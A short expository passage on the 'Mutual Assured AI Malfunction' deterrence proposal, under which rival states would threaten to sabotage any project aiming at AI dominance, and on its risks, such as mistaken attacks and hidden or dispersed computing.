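Deterrence by threat of sabotage would not need a treaty. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state trying to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking its data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat could discourage a reckless project without any negotiation, but each government would have to know how close its rivals were to superintelligence and where they were doing the work. A mistaken attack could start a war, and fear of sabotage would encourage governments to hide their computers or spread them out. An attack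 can also make a program harder to monitor, as when inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.
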